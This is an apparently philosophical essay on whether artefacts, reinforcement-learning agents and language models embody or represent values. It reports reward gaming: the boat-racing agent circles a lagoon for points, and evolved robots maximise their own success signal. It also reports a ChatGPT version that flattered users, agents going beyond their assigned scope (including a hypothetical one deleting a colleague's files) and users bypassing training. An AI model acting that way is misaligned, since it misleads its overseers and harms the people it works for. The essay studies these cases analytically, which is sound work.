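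Pitt can accept that technology makes a moral difference. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, retells an example in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die; otherwise, nobody is hurt. Pitt can agree that the bomb matters and still hold that the only values involved are the terrorist's.

The most famous counterexample is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses in order to keep Black people, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians dispute this, but Pitt thinks that even if it is true, it is evidence only about Moses. Someone looking for the racism in a bridge's blueprint could point to the height, but the blueprint also gives the depth of the roadbed, and nothing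 on it marks either number as expressing a value. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller objects that Pitt confuses whether an artefact embodies a value with whether anyone can see that value in it. High bars across a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because few passers-by notice what they are for. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. This test answers the challenge about the blueprint, because the roadbed must be deep enough to carry traffic whoever is travelling, but on Winner's version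 of events only the wish to keep buses out explains the bridges' height. If low bridges were also much cheaper to build, however, Miller's test would not settle whether they embody a value.

Miller also objects that Pitt's definition nearly settles the question by itself, since it is unclear how a material object could contain an endorsement. He instead defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking states of affairs by desirability. He points out that one can value the beauty of mathematics without any motivation to do mathematics. He is probably right about motivation, but his definition seems too broad. An examiner's mark scheme is a basis for ranking answers from better to worse, and it would be odd to call that sheet of paper a value.

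### What it takes to embody a value

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter in the same book as Pitt's, give two conditions for an artefact to embody a value:

1. Its designers made it for the sake of that value.
2. The properties they gave it can help to achieve the value when people use it properly and in suitable conditions.

The second condition must also hold because of the first.

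Their main example is a sea dyke. Engineers build dykes to protect people from flooding, and this function is so close to the value of safety that it is hard to describe one without the other. A kitchen knife is different, because its function is to cut. Cutting vegetables may be good for someone's health, and cutting a person may kill them, but designers do not make ordinary knives for either purpose, so these knives embody neither health nor killing.

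A speed bump can damage a car's suspension, so even drivers who don't care about pedestrians will slow down for it. One can describe this function without mentioning safety. If a council installs a bump outside a school to protect children, and slower cars do hit fewer children, the bump embodies safety. An identical bump that the council installs on another street only to reduce noise embodies quiet, even if it saves just as many lives.

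The link between the two conditions excludes lucky accidents. Suppose the council makes the bump outside the school too shallow to slow anybody, but the bump happens to divert rainwater that used to freeze on the crossing. The council intended safety, and fewer people now get hurt slipping, but the bump doesn't embody safety because its success has nothing to do with the plan.

Designers can therefore intend a value that their artefact doesn't embody, as with the smoke alarm that stays silent through every fire. An artefact can also realise a value that nobody intended. A railway embankment may happen to keep the sea out of a village, as a dyke would, but it doesn't embody safety from flooding if its engineers only wanted a level track. And an artefact can embody a value that its use doesn't realise. If the keeper of a dyke leaves its floodgate open in a storm, the village floods, but this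 is no reason to deny that the engineers built safety into the dyke.

The embankment might have exactly the same shape as a dyke and be made of the same earth. Tollon therefore asks why, if so much depends on what designers intended, we shouldn't say that the values are in the designers' heads. He also takes two objections from the philosopher Michael Klenk. The first is that we often can't find out what designers intended, especially when one engineer copies another's device for a different purpose. The second is that past intentions cannot change, although people keep finding new uses for old things. Van de Poel's answer to the second objection is that people who work out a new use and teach it to others have in effect redesigned the artefact, even if they don't change its physical structure.

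Klenk proposes instead that an artefact embodies a value if it enables actions that we have reason to favour or oppose, whatever anyone intended. The embankment then embodies safety, but artefacts enable so many actions that it becomes too easy to attribute values to them. Even a spoon can be used to kill someone. Tollon suggests grading artefacts by how strongly they invite an action, so that an assault rifle invites killing more strongly than a small handgun does. Someone deciding whether to ban a product should probably care more about what it invites people to do than about what its makers intended. The makers' intentions are more useful for deciding whom to blame and what counts as a malfunction.

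The objection that values exist only in the designers' heads is half right. The silent smoke alarm shows that good intentions don't put a value into the product, and a dyke goes on protecting a village long after its engineers are dead. Miller thinks this endurance makes talk of values in artefacts more than a figure of speech. Pitt could agree about the dyke and correctly add that it still endorses nothing, but Kroes and van de Poel's conditions don't require an artefact to endorse anything.

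### Machines that change after their design

In 2020 van de Poel extended these conditions to AI systems. He counts the people who operate such a system, and the rules they follow, as part of it. Unlike older systems of this kind, such as airports, an AI system also contains artificial agents, which act on their own and adapt, and rules in computer code that govern how those agents behave.

A machine that adapts can lose a value its designers built into it. Suppose a hospital commissions a program that at first allocates beds fairly, but also learns from the occasions when staff overrule it. Staff tend to give way to patients whose relatives complain, so after a year the program moves those patients up the list without prompting. The designers' intentions haven't changed, but proper use of the program no longer leads to fair treatment. Van de Poel says that such a system has disembodied the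 value. A dyke can also stop protecting people, but an inspector can see it crumbling, whereas the program may look as efficient as ever.

This is one reason van de Poel, in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, considers AI systems more prone to unintended effects than other technology, and harder to control. He recommends that people keep monitoring and redesigning these systems, and he suggests that designers might prevent a system from altering some of its coded rules. In the hospital, one such rule could require the program to ignore who has complained.

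He also argues that a whole system can embody a value even if many of its parts do not. The system embodies the value if it serves that value because of the parts that people designed for it. For example, a rule that a nurse must review every decision by a hospital program to make a patient wait might make the hospital's procedure fair, even though the program by itself is not. An engineer who wants a fair system may therefore do better to improve the rules around the program than to give the program a sense of fairness.

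Van de Poel still distinguishes AI systems from people. Humans can have values and build them into other things, but he considers it a category mistake to say that they embody values, because nobody designed humans. He thinks artificial agents cannot build values into things because they have no intentions. His view implies that a system that picks up its moral standards from its surroundings, rather than from its designers, initially embodies no values, however well it behaves.

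Van de Poel holds that designers have a duty to redesign a product once it causes systematic harm, even if nobody wanted that harm. For example, a recommendation system built to please its customers may steadily show them falsehoods that they enjoy. He denies that the system embodies untruth, since its designers had no such aim, but until they redesign it, it fails to embody a value that it should. His denial seems right for the first few months. If the company studies the effect, finds it profitable and leaves the system unchanged for ten years, it is hard to see why the lack of an original intention should still matter.

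### Whether choosing is enough for Pitt

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, try to refute the neutrality thesis using Pitt's own definition of values. Pitt connects values with decisions, since values rank our options and move us to choose. Bridges and razors make no decisions, but some AI systems do. AlphaGo, for example, has the goal of winning at Go and changes the board with each move to get closer to a win. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that a goal is a preferred state of affairs, so a system that chooses actions to reach a morally better state of affairs has moral values embedded in it. They don't claim that such a system has consciousness or desires.

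They require a machine to represent morality in some way before they count a value as embedded in it. A cash machine reliably shows customers their true balance, but it does this by following instructions, with no representation of honesty, so they deny that honesty is embedded in it. They contrast the cash machine with a system that has an internal model for ranking options morally. In their example, a customer in a bookshop could slip an expensive book into her bag without anyone noticing. A model of honesty would rank putting the book back above stealing it.

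It is not clear that the cash machine should fail. Swoboda and Lauwaert also say that we can refute the neutrality thesis just by showing that a technology's design gives us good reason to expect results in line with some value. The cash machine's design gives us excellent reason to expect it to show true balances. By that standard, dykes also refute the thesis, and it makes no difference whether a system can choose. A moral ranking is useful for another reason, since it may help the system in situations its designers never thought about.

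### An artificial conscience and an ethical prompt

Swoboda and Lauwaert's evidence comes from experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The experiments used 134 text-based adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and chooses an action. In one scene, a masked hunter called Renfrew is holding the player at gunpoint when an ally distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. The researchers labelled scenes and actions under 13 headings, including killing, stealing, spying and manipulation, and measured how often different agents did these things.

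Some of the agents learned through rewards to finish the games and collect as many achievements as possible. One achievement was for eliminating Renfrew, so an agent trained only for these goals could earn a reward by shooting him.

To restrain such an agent, the researchers added what they called an artificial conscience, a language model further trained on everyday situations that people had intuitively labelled as wrong or not wrong. It scored each available action for immorality. The higher the score, the more the system reduced the reward the agent expected from that action. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's bookshop example, returning the book might score −1 and smuggling it out might score 2.

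The effect depends on how much weight the score has. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 6 for smuggling the book out and 3 for returning it, and the theft has an immorality score of 2. Only positive scores count, so returning the book carries no penalty. If each point of immorality subtracts 1 from the reward, smuggling is still worth 4, and the agent steals the book. If each point subtracts 2, smuggling is worth only 2, and the agent returns it. The conscience gives the theft the same score in both cases, but the designers decide how much that score counts.

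The other method, ethical prompting, needs no further training. The researchers had a language model play the games and told it to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm anyone, and not to be greedy or power-hungry.

Swoboda and Lauwaert compare each kind of agent with a version without the moral component. The agent with a conscience did better under 10 of the 13 headings and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 with the ethical prompt did better under 12 headings and very slightly worse on deception. When also instructed not to care about achievements, it behaved better than any other agent. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the people who labelled the everyday situations had not clearly marked white lies as wrong, whereas the researchers counted them as deception in the games. They did not have the data to check this.

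These results show that designers in 2023 could make an agent behave better by either method. They don't support Swoboda and Lauwaert's stronger statement that the agents' decisions were consistently in line with moral values. An agent can improve under many headings without improving much, and one that steals less than an agent that ignores morality may still steal often. The agent with the best result didn't care about achievements, some of which required wrongdoing, including one for being very cruel to a child. It therefore had less to gain by behaving badly, which could explain its better behavior and makes that behavior weaker evidence of moral values.

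### Endorsing a ranking or carrying it out

Even if the agents had behaved perfectly, this would not show that they endorsed anything, because even a person can rank options by a standard and choose accordingly without endorsing it. An examiner, for example, ranks answers by a mark scheme that the exam board endorses, and acts on the ranking, but she may think the scheme is foolish because it rewards long words.

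Having no other point of view does not make a machine endorse its goal. A machine that sorts eggs by size has no other point of view, and nobody thinks that it endorses large eggs. Swoboda and Lauwaert could reply that the examiner puts aside opinions of her own while the agent has none, but that difference would not show that the agent endorses anything. Pursuing a goal is not enough for endorsement either, since a homing torpedo pursues ships without endorsing hitting them.

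Suppose an engineer reverses a sign in the program, so that a high score for immorality now raises the agent's expected reward. The agent will smuggle the book out of the shop, although the conscience still gives theft a score of 2. This alone doesn't show that the agent lacked values, since a surgeon who rewired an honest woman's brain might also turn her into a thief, and she would still have valued honesty before the operation. But her honesty had other support. She could imagine the shopkeeper's loss, she would have been ashamed to be caught, and she would have tried to stop the surgeon if he had told her his plan. The agent's moral score is connected to its actions only by the sign and weight the designers chose, and nothing else in the agent would count against changing them.

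It is harder to say that the agent merely carries out someone else's endorsement when it faces a case nobody foresaw. The people who labelled everyday situations presumably never considered what to do about a masked hunter in a jungle. Still, someone can carry out another person's wishes in a case that person never considered. An assistant who has bought paintings for a collector for twenty years could probably choose one more after the collector's death, and the choice would reflect the collector's taste rather than the assistant's.

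This explanation works only when the other person would have approved of the choice. A machine can act on a moral ranking that neither it nor anyone else endorses. The agent with the conscience deceived people more than the agent without it, which the researchers didn't want. No person endorsed the extra deception, but that doesn't mean the agent did, just as the robot that learned to slide did not make sliding its own aim merely because no engineer had intended it.

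Ethical prompting is more ambiguous. An employee who is honest only while a notice about honesty hangs on the wall is following the notice, but a sign asking walkers to shut the gate may remind them of the farmer's sheep, which they already care about. Both the employee and the walkers would behave better with the sign than without it. The games compared only how the model behaved with and without its instructions, so they cannot show which case it resembles.

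Swoboda and Lauwaert have shown that designers can build a moral standard into how a machine chooses, which they cannot do with a bridge. Pitt can accept the experimental results and still keep his definition, because the endorsement it requires could belong entirely to the designers.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. If a value is only a preference, and a preference is only a ranking, then any system that ranks its options has values by definition. Ahmed and colleagues also observe that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models that act as judges. An engineer could now train an artificial conscience on another model's verdicts without reading any of them. The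 result might still embody honesty, if she built it to promote honesty and it did. But she would have endorsed only honesty in general, while relying on the other model's verdicts for what honesty requires.

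## When an internal signal represents value

The artificial conscience in the text-based games scored every action by how immoral it was, and the score affected what the agent did. Many other quantities inside a machine rise and fall with how well something is going, but most of them don't represent value. For example, a restaurant's dishwasher uses more electricity when business is good, but only because there are more dirty plates.

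Suppose the owner goes abroad for a month and checks the dishwasher's electricity use every morning to decide whether to hire another waiter. For her, the reading represents how good business is. It can also be wrong, because a faulty valve could keep the machine running all night after an evening with few customers.

Similarly, a state inside a machine represents value for the machine itself if the machine uses the state to guide its choices and the state can be wrong. The state can be wrong only if it is judged against a separate standard. If "good business" just meant a high reading on the dishwasher, the reading could never mislead the owner.

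### Predicting reward

The clearest candidate in a machine is the value function of reinforcement learning. The value of a situation is all the reward the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

value = expected total of (next reward + γ × the reward after that + γ² × the one after that + …)

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 when it comes two steps later. A situation can therefore have a high value without bringing any immediate reward. Aronowitz gives the example of ordering an ice cream, which has a high value but a low reward because we have to wait to eat it.

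The system usually has to learn these values through the same kind of correction as in Q-learning, but it can keep one estimate for each situation instead of one for each action. The prediction error is the difference between the old estimate and the corrected value implied by the latest move.

Imagine a robot that starts at a gate, goes along a corridor and reaches a kitchen, where picking up a tray earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Nothing else earns a reward. All the robot's estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error.

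On the first run, the estimates for the gate and corridor are zero and the robot receives no reward in either place, so there is no error. In the kitchen the error is 10, and the kitchen's estimate rises to 5. On the second run, moving from the corridor to the kitchen still brings no reward, but the kitchen's estimate is now 5. The error for the corridor is therefore 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25. The gate's estimate starts to rise on the third run.

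| | Gate | Corridor | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one run | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After two runs | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three runs | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After very many runs | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The robot can learn before a run ends. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter on this method, gives the example of a driver who expects to get home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and thinks she needs another 25, so she can start revising her original estimate towards 50 minutes while still in the car.

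If the robot also uses its estimates to decide where to go, those estimates meet both conditions. Suppose it can turn off at the gate into a garden worth 6, and one day the kitchen staff stop leaving trays. The corridor is now worth nothing, but the robot still estimates it at 9, which makes it worth 8.1 from the gate, so the robot skips the garden and goes on to the kitchen. This wasted trip lowers only the kitchen's estimate. A second lowers the corridor's estimate to 6.75, or about 6.1 from the gate, which is still more than the garden. The robot makes three wasted trips because its estimates are wrong, and only then changes its route.

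Brains may make similar corrections. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 1997 study in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave animals juice for pressing a lever when a light came on. The firing rates of certain dopamine neurons reflected the difference between expected and actual value. However, *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) notes that the evidence for value representations in the brain is weaker than researchers had realised.

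### Reward, intention and the system's own good

The estimates in this example could represent future reward, what the robot's designer wanted, or what is good for the robot. It is hard to tell which one they represent when all three coincide, but the three sometimes differ.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described an agent they trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

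A value function for this agent would give the lagoon a high number, which is right as an estimate of future reward but badly wrong as an estimate of the prospect of winning the race. Future reward is the better interpretation, because the agent changes its estimate when it receives more or less reward than it predicted, and never because it has failed to finish. A researcher may still take the number as a measure of how the race is going, and would then be misled.

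This answer may change if the engineers revise the reward after every failure and keep only the versions of the agent that finish races. The final value function would then exist partly because its high estimates coincided with good racing. If past selection can give a thing its function, there is some reason to say that these estimates function to represent success in the race. A high estimate for an illegal shortcut would then be an error, even if the shortcut earned plenty of reward.

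Neither reward nor success in the race is the same as what is good for the boat, which includes not being on fire. A designer can tie reward more closely to the machine's own condition, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula for hunger and thirst does, but a value function learned from that reward will represent what is good for the machine only as accurately as the formula does.

The robot seems to represent how good a situation is by the standard its reward sets, just as a chess program represents how good a position is for winning at chess. This is a modest claim, since the standard may be worthless. One could object that a prediction of reward no more represents value than a prediction of rainfall does. But the robot goes one way rather than another because it predicts more reward there, whereas a rain gauge does nothing with its reading.

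Estimates also can't represent differences that the system's description of the world leaves out. Aronowitz imagines three robots working in hedge mazes. One has to find its way through and may need only a floor plan. Another trims the hedges and needs to represent their length and height, and a third removes obstacles and needs to represent their weight. If the trimming robot's description of the maze contains only hedges, a child asleep behind one of them cannot lower the value the robot gives to cutting there.

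### Value systems in brains and robots

Engineers supply the reward in most of these examples, but an animal has to judge for itself how it is doing. The biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that parts of the brain, which he called value systems, do this. According to his theory of neuronal group selection, the brain organises itself by something like natural selection. If a baby moves her arm in many ways and one movement brings her hand close to a toy, a value system for reaching becomes active, and its signal strengthens the connections that produced the movement.

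The value system does not specify which muscles should move, so babies can learn to reach whether their arms are long or short. The rest of the brain has no standard of its own for success. In Edelman's theory, evolution has specified the value systems by the time the embryo develops, and they do not change in response to their own signals.

The idea spread to robotics. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence* that an autonomous agent in the real world needs a way of judging what is good for it, and that a value system provides one. *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurobots* (Krichmar and Rohrbein, 2021) describes value systems as signalling the salience of things in an organism's surroundings, which changes its nervous system and so its behaviour. A fire engine's siren and the smell of fresh bread are both salient, but a signal that marked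 only their salience would not represent either as good or bad. Value systems of the kind Edelman, Pfeifer and Scheier had in mind need a signal that can distinguish success from failure.

Pfeifer and Scheier recognised that it is hard to choose how specific a value system should be. One that responds only when a hand approaches a red cup will not help a robot learn much else, while one that responds to almost any contact will not narrow down what the robot learns. The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska raised a deeper worry, asking whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine". If one part of the brain already knows what is good and directs how the rest learns, the theory has not explained how anything comes to be good or bad for the animal.

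### A robot that estimated its own success

In *“Value Signals” and Adaptation* (2006), Marieke Rohde and Ezequiel Di Paolo investigated how a value signal might work by simulating a small robot. It had two wheels and two light sensors, one facing 60 degrees left and the other 60 degrees right. Each sensor covered a half-circle, so both could detect a light roughly straight ahead. The sensors registered only whether a light was in range, not how bright it was, so they gave no direct measure of distance. A small neural network controlled the wheels, and an extra neuron produced a signal between 0 and 1.

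Rohde and Di Paolo produced the network by artificial selection, repeatedly keeping the best third of a population of 30 networks and varying them. In each test, four to six lights appeared one after another, at random angles and at distances of 40 to 120 units from the robot, which was 4 units across. A network got one score for approaching the lights and another for how accurately its signal followed the robot's progress. Rohde and Di Paolo multiplied the two scores, so a robot that found lights very well but had a useless signal scored almost nothing. At this stage the signal had no effect on the wheels.

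They then analysed one evolved robot whose way of estimating its progress was typical. Its signal followed its distance from the light remarkably well, although the network was about as simple as it could be and had almost no memory. The signal depended only on which sensors detected the light:

| Sensors detecting the light | Signal | Movement | Usual stage of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | About 0 | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | Light not found |
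| Right only | About 0 | Sharply to the right | Light not found |
| Both | About 0.5 | Almost straight ahead | Approaching |
| Left only | About 0.8 | To the left | Circling the light |

This rule worked because of how the robot moved, although counting light on the left as good and light on the right as bad seems absurd by itself. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light. That sensor then stayed on throughout the approach, while the light moved in and out of the right sensor's range. When the robot arrived, it circled anticlockwise with the light always on its left. The nearly straight parts of its path got shorter as it approached, so the average signal rose gradually, even though the signal had only three levels.

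On one occasion, a light reappeared by chance within range of the left sensor only. The signal was high although the robot was still far from the light, and Rohde and Di Paolo's measure of progress had fallen to zero. They interpreted the signal as better than their measure, because the robot was in a good position to reach the light soon. This is reasonable if the signal represents the robot's prospects, but not if it represents distance. Nothing in the robot determines which it represents, because the robot didn't use the signal for anything. The signal therefore failed the condition that a state must guide choice, however closely it matched the robot's success.

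### Learning from the signal

Next, Rohde and Di Paolo used the signal as Edelman's theory uses a value system. They kept the part of the network that produced it fixed and let only the three connections from the sensors to the wheels evolve. This time they selected the robots with the highest signal, regardless of how close those robots came to the light.

The robots soon became worse at finding lights, although their connections had changed only slightly. After 50 generations, a robot would avoid the light and travel round it in a large circle. This kept the light in range of the left sensor and out of range of the right one, which was enough to produce the signal. Rohde and Di Paolo called this "semantic drift". The signal had indicated success only because of how the robot moved, and selecting for the signal changed that movement.

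Something similar could happen in a shop where sales are high whenever the queue is long. If the manager starts paying staff according to its length, they can earn more by serving slowly. The queue will get longer, but it will no longer show that the shop is doing well.

In another experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo let the neuron that produced the signal influence the rest of the network. Most often, the neuron evolved a connection to itself, which improved the signal but not the robot's ability to find lights. But in some robots, finding lights depended crucially on the neuron. There it only passed on an inverted signal from the right-hand sensor, which helped the robot turn left when the light moved out of that sensor's range.

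This result makes the condition about guiding choice more demanding. A state represents value only if the system uses it in a way that makes sense because the state stands for how good or bad something is. In these robots, the neuron's activity matched their success and affected what they did, but they used it as information about the right sensor, not about success. The tray-fetching robot, by contrast, goes wherever the estimate is highest, which is a good policy only if the estimates are roughly correct about future reward.

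Rohde and Di Paolo also found that robots evolved only to find lights were better at it than robots that also had to estimate their own success. To test whether there was a trade-off between the two abilities, as they suspected, they took robots that were already good at finding lights and evolved the signal afterwards, either fixing the robots' movements or letting them continue to evolve. They expected the robots whose movements could still evolve to do better, since they could come to move in ways that made their success easier to estimate. But on average the robots with fixed movements were better at both tasks. Even small changes in movement seemed to disrupt the estimate, which helps explain why selecting for the signal had ruined the robots' behaviour so quickly.

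### Why Rohde and Di Paolo doubt that a module can carry value

Rohde and Di Paolo conclude from these simulations that if a value system depends on how the animal behaves, it will change its own meaning whenever it changes the animal's behaviour. To avoid this, it would have to be fixed and separate from the rest of the animal. But living bodies continually rebuild themselves, and it is hard to see how one part could be exempt. If a small change made the value system go wrong, the rest of the animal could not notice or correct the error, because it would have no standard of its own. A fixed system could also never produce new values in situations unlike any the animal's ancestors faced.

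In *Horizons for the enactive mind* (2010), Di Paolo, De Jaegher and Rohde accept that the brain contains structures like those Edelman described, and that these are important for learning, but they deny that such a structure makes judgments on its own. They compare locating value in one part of an organism to locating a car's speed in its accelerator pedal. They give the example of a patient who takes larger and larger doses of a drug, until his body depends on it and would die without it. Doses that would once have harmed him are now necessary, because his whole body has changed.

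The patient's case supports their view that what is good for an organism depends on the whole organism, but it leaves open the possibility that a part of him can represent what is good for him. If he had a built-in detector that still responded to the drug as a poison, the detector would now be wrong. A detector must be able to be wrong in this way to represent value, so the error is evidence that it is unreliable but not that it fails to represent anything.

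A signal can also depend on its context and still represent something. The needle of a car's fuel gauge represents how much petrol is left, although it does so only because of the float, the wiring and the shape of the tank. In a car with a different tank, the same needle position might correspond to twice as much petrol.

Ordinary value functions depend on behaviour too, because they are always relative to a policy, the system's way of choosing actions. With trays back in the kitchen, the corridor is worth 9 to a robot that always goes straight there. If the robot instead wanders into an empty cupboard half the time, the corridor is worth only 4.5, though the building has not changed. The robot's old estimate of 9 would be too high at first, but it would move towards 4.5 as the robot kept comparing its predictions with the reward it received.

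The signal in Rohde and Di Paolo's simulated robot was the only standard of success during the later evolution, so when it stopped matching the robot's distance from the light, nothing could detect or correct the error. Many learning systems have one component that chooses actions and another, usually called a critic, that estimates how good the results will be. The critic keeps learning as the behaviour changes, which can prevent this kind of drift.

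But the critic learns from reward, which something has to supply. If the robot generated its own reward by a fixed rule, such as "light on the left is good", a critic would learn to predict that reward perfectly while the robot circled the light at a distance. Engineers can measure success from outside the robot and correct the rule. An animal has nobody to correct its standards, and natural selection works over generations, too slowly to help an individual whose standards have gone wrong. So Rohde and Di Paolo's argument is much stronger against the claim that a value system is enough to let an autonomous agent judge for itself than against the claim that a separate component can represent value.

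Di Paolo and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Di Paolo as a first step towards an alternative. In the simulated robot, each neuron adjusted its connections to keep its own activity within a certain range. Artificial selection favoured networks that kept their neurons in range and steered the robot towards lights. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light. Over time it started approaching lights again, though none of its ancestors had had their sensors swapped. Losing the light disrupted the neurons' activity, and their connections kept changing until the robot found the light again, without any component evaluating how well the search was going.

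Di Paolo and colleagues say that light has positive value for this robot. That seems too strong, since the light only helped keep the robot's neurons in a range that the experimenter had linked to light through selection. But the simulation suggests that a system can recover a useful response to something without a separate signal for how good that thing is.

### Tracking value without representing it

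A common family of learning methods provides a clearer example. Policy-gradient methods adjust how likely the system is to take each action, and in their basic form they do not store estimates of value for the system to consult when it acts. Suppose the tray-fetching robot is equally likely to enter the corridor or turn off into an empty yard. It enters the corridor and eventually collects its reward of 10, which is worth 8.1 from the gate. In a simple version of the method, a number for its tendency to enter the corridor then changes as follows:

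new tendency = old tendency + α × total discounted reward × (1 − probability of entering the corridor)

If α is 0.1, the tendency rises by 0.1 × 8.1 × 0.5, or about 0.4. Under the usual formula for turning tendencies into probabilities, the robot is then about 60% likely to enter the corridor next time. After enough runs it will almost always go that way.

Every successful run raises the tendency a little, even though the corridor route is still worth 8.1. No level of the tendency would be correct, so it is not an estimate of reward. It is more natural to say that the trained robot tracks value without representing it. The robot reliably goes where the reward is, but if its tendency represented the corridor as better than the yard, then almost any disposition to do one thing rather than another would represent value.

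Fox and Loewenstein argue that these methods still need value for learning. The immediate reward for entering the corridor is zero, so if the formula used only that, the robot would never learn to prefer the corridor. The formula also needs the total reward that followed over the whole run, which is a rough estimate of the action's value. The system discards this total after using it, but Fox and Loewenstein consider the whole learning procedure part of the agent, not just the network that chooses actions.

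They are probably right about a system that is still learning. The system uses the total to decide which tendencies to strengthen, and the total can be wrong as an estimate, for example after a lucky run. But engineers often stop the training and use the finished network by itself, and the training method doesn't require that network to contain an estimate of value.

Some language models learn in a similar way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful answer is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The training makes answers like the successful one more likely, without requiring the model to learn a value function. The model could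 still develop internal states that work like a value function, but researchers would have to examine it to find out.

Living things can be harder to classify than trained networks. A bacterium might swim towards an artificial sweetener as if it were sugar. If a chemical state inside the bacterium stands for "more food this way" and controls how it swims, that state misrepresents the sweetener as food, and the bacterium may represent value in a very simple way. If its response is better described as a tendency to keep going when certain molecules reach its surface, it only tracks food, and imperfectly. There may be no sharp boundary between these descriptions.

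### Representing value without valuing

A system can represent value without valuing what it represents as good. While playing White, a chess program can give each position a number for how good it is for Black, and choose moves that keep this number low. The number guides its choices and can be wrong, but the program doesn't value Black's success, even if valuing something only means wanting it. Similarly, a blackmailer decides how much money to demand using an accurate idea of how bad exposure would be for his victim, but he doesn't care about her reputation.

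It is less clear whether a system values something when it represents that thing as good by the standard the system itself acts on. If valuing is wanting, the tray-fetching robot values collecting trays, because it has that aim. But its estimates don't show that it judges trays worth collecting, or that it would feel anything like disappointment, or even behave as if it did, if the kitchen closed. When the trays disappeared, its estimates fell and it went to the garden.

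Valuing something may not require a value signal. Critics of value-based theories doubt that the brain compares different actions in a common currency. Even if they were right, we would not conclude that people value nothing. A mother's love for her son might consist in what she notices, feels and does, with no single brain state that represents how good his happiness is. For the same reason, failing to find a value signal inside a machine would not show that nothing matters to it.

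## Whether language models have values

Language models are the hardest case for the view that a machine has one fixed function and therefore no values. Developers first train them on a single objective, predicting the next word, and then train them to follow some instructions and decline others. A user may ask the finished system to check a contract or to comfort her after a funeral. If all this is one function, it is something like helping whoever asks, within the developer's limits. That takes a lot of evaluation, unlike keeping a room warm. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for career advice. Any useful answer gives some weight to money, fulfilment and the family's expectations, and an instruction to be helpful doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

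*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treats agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this more or less independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has several of these capacities to a small degree. An agent built on a language model can have them to a much greater degree. If you ask it for a cinema ticket, it might look up showings and reviews, consider what you have liked before, and pay, though you still chose the goal. Chai and Railton agree with Heylighen that people currently set most of these systems' goals, while the systems work out subordinate ones. But they don't think this is essential to being an agent, since agents in nature also change their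 final goals.

In 2026, developers reported that some of their agents had gone beyond their assigned scope. This counts against the idea that a fixed function determines what a machine will do or aim at, because nobody assigned the extra steps. But it doesn't show that the agents valued anything. An agent told to make a program run faster might delete a colleague's files to free up space while still pursuing somebody else's goal, just because nothing in its training made it stay within the task.

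### The values that developers intend

Some developers publish statements of the values they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Kroes and van de Poel set two conditions for a thing to embody a value, that its designers made it for the sake of that value and that its proper use helps to achieve it. The published statements are good evidence that a model meets the first condition but poor evidence that it meets the second. Chai and Railton describe a change to ChatGPT, apparently meant to make it more supportive, that made it flatter people and become less useful. OpenAI withdrew that version. It didn't embody support, even if its designers intended it to, because it failed the second condition.

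Huang and colleagues at Anthropic looked for values in what the company's Claude models write to users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on fact. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled the values in them. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence an answer. They explicitly based this on patterns in the answers and made no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

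"Values in the Wild", a 2025 study of conversations with Claude, identified 3,307 different values in the model's responses. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Many others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content.

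This study bears mainly on whether the models embody their designers' values. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the labels fit those aims. However, an answer can express a value without achieving it. Advice about healthy boundaries may be bad, and to find out we would have to know what happened to the person who took it. The study also found a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", each in fewer than 0.16% of conversations. Some of these seemed to come from users who had bypassed the model's training. Those cases are weak evidence against embodiment, because the second condition concerns proper use.

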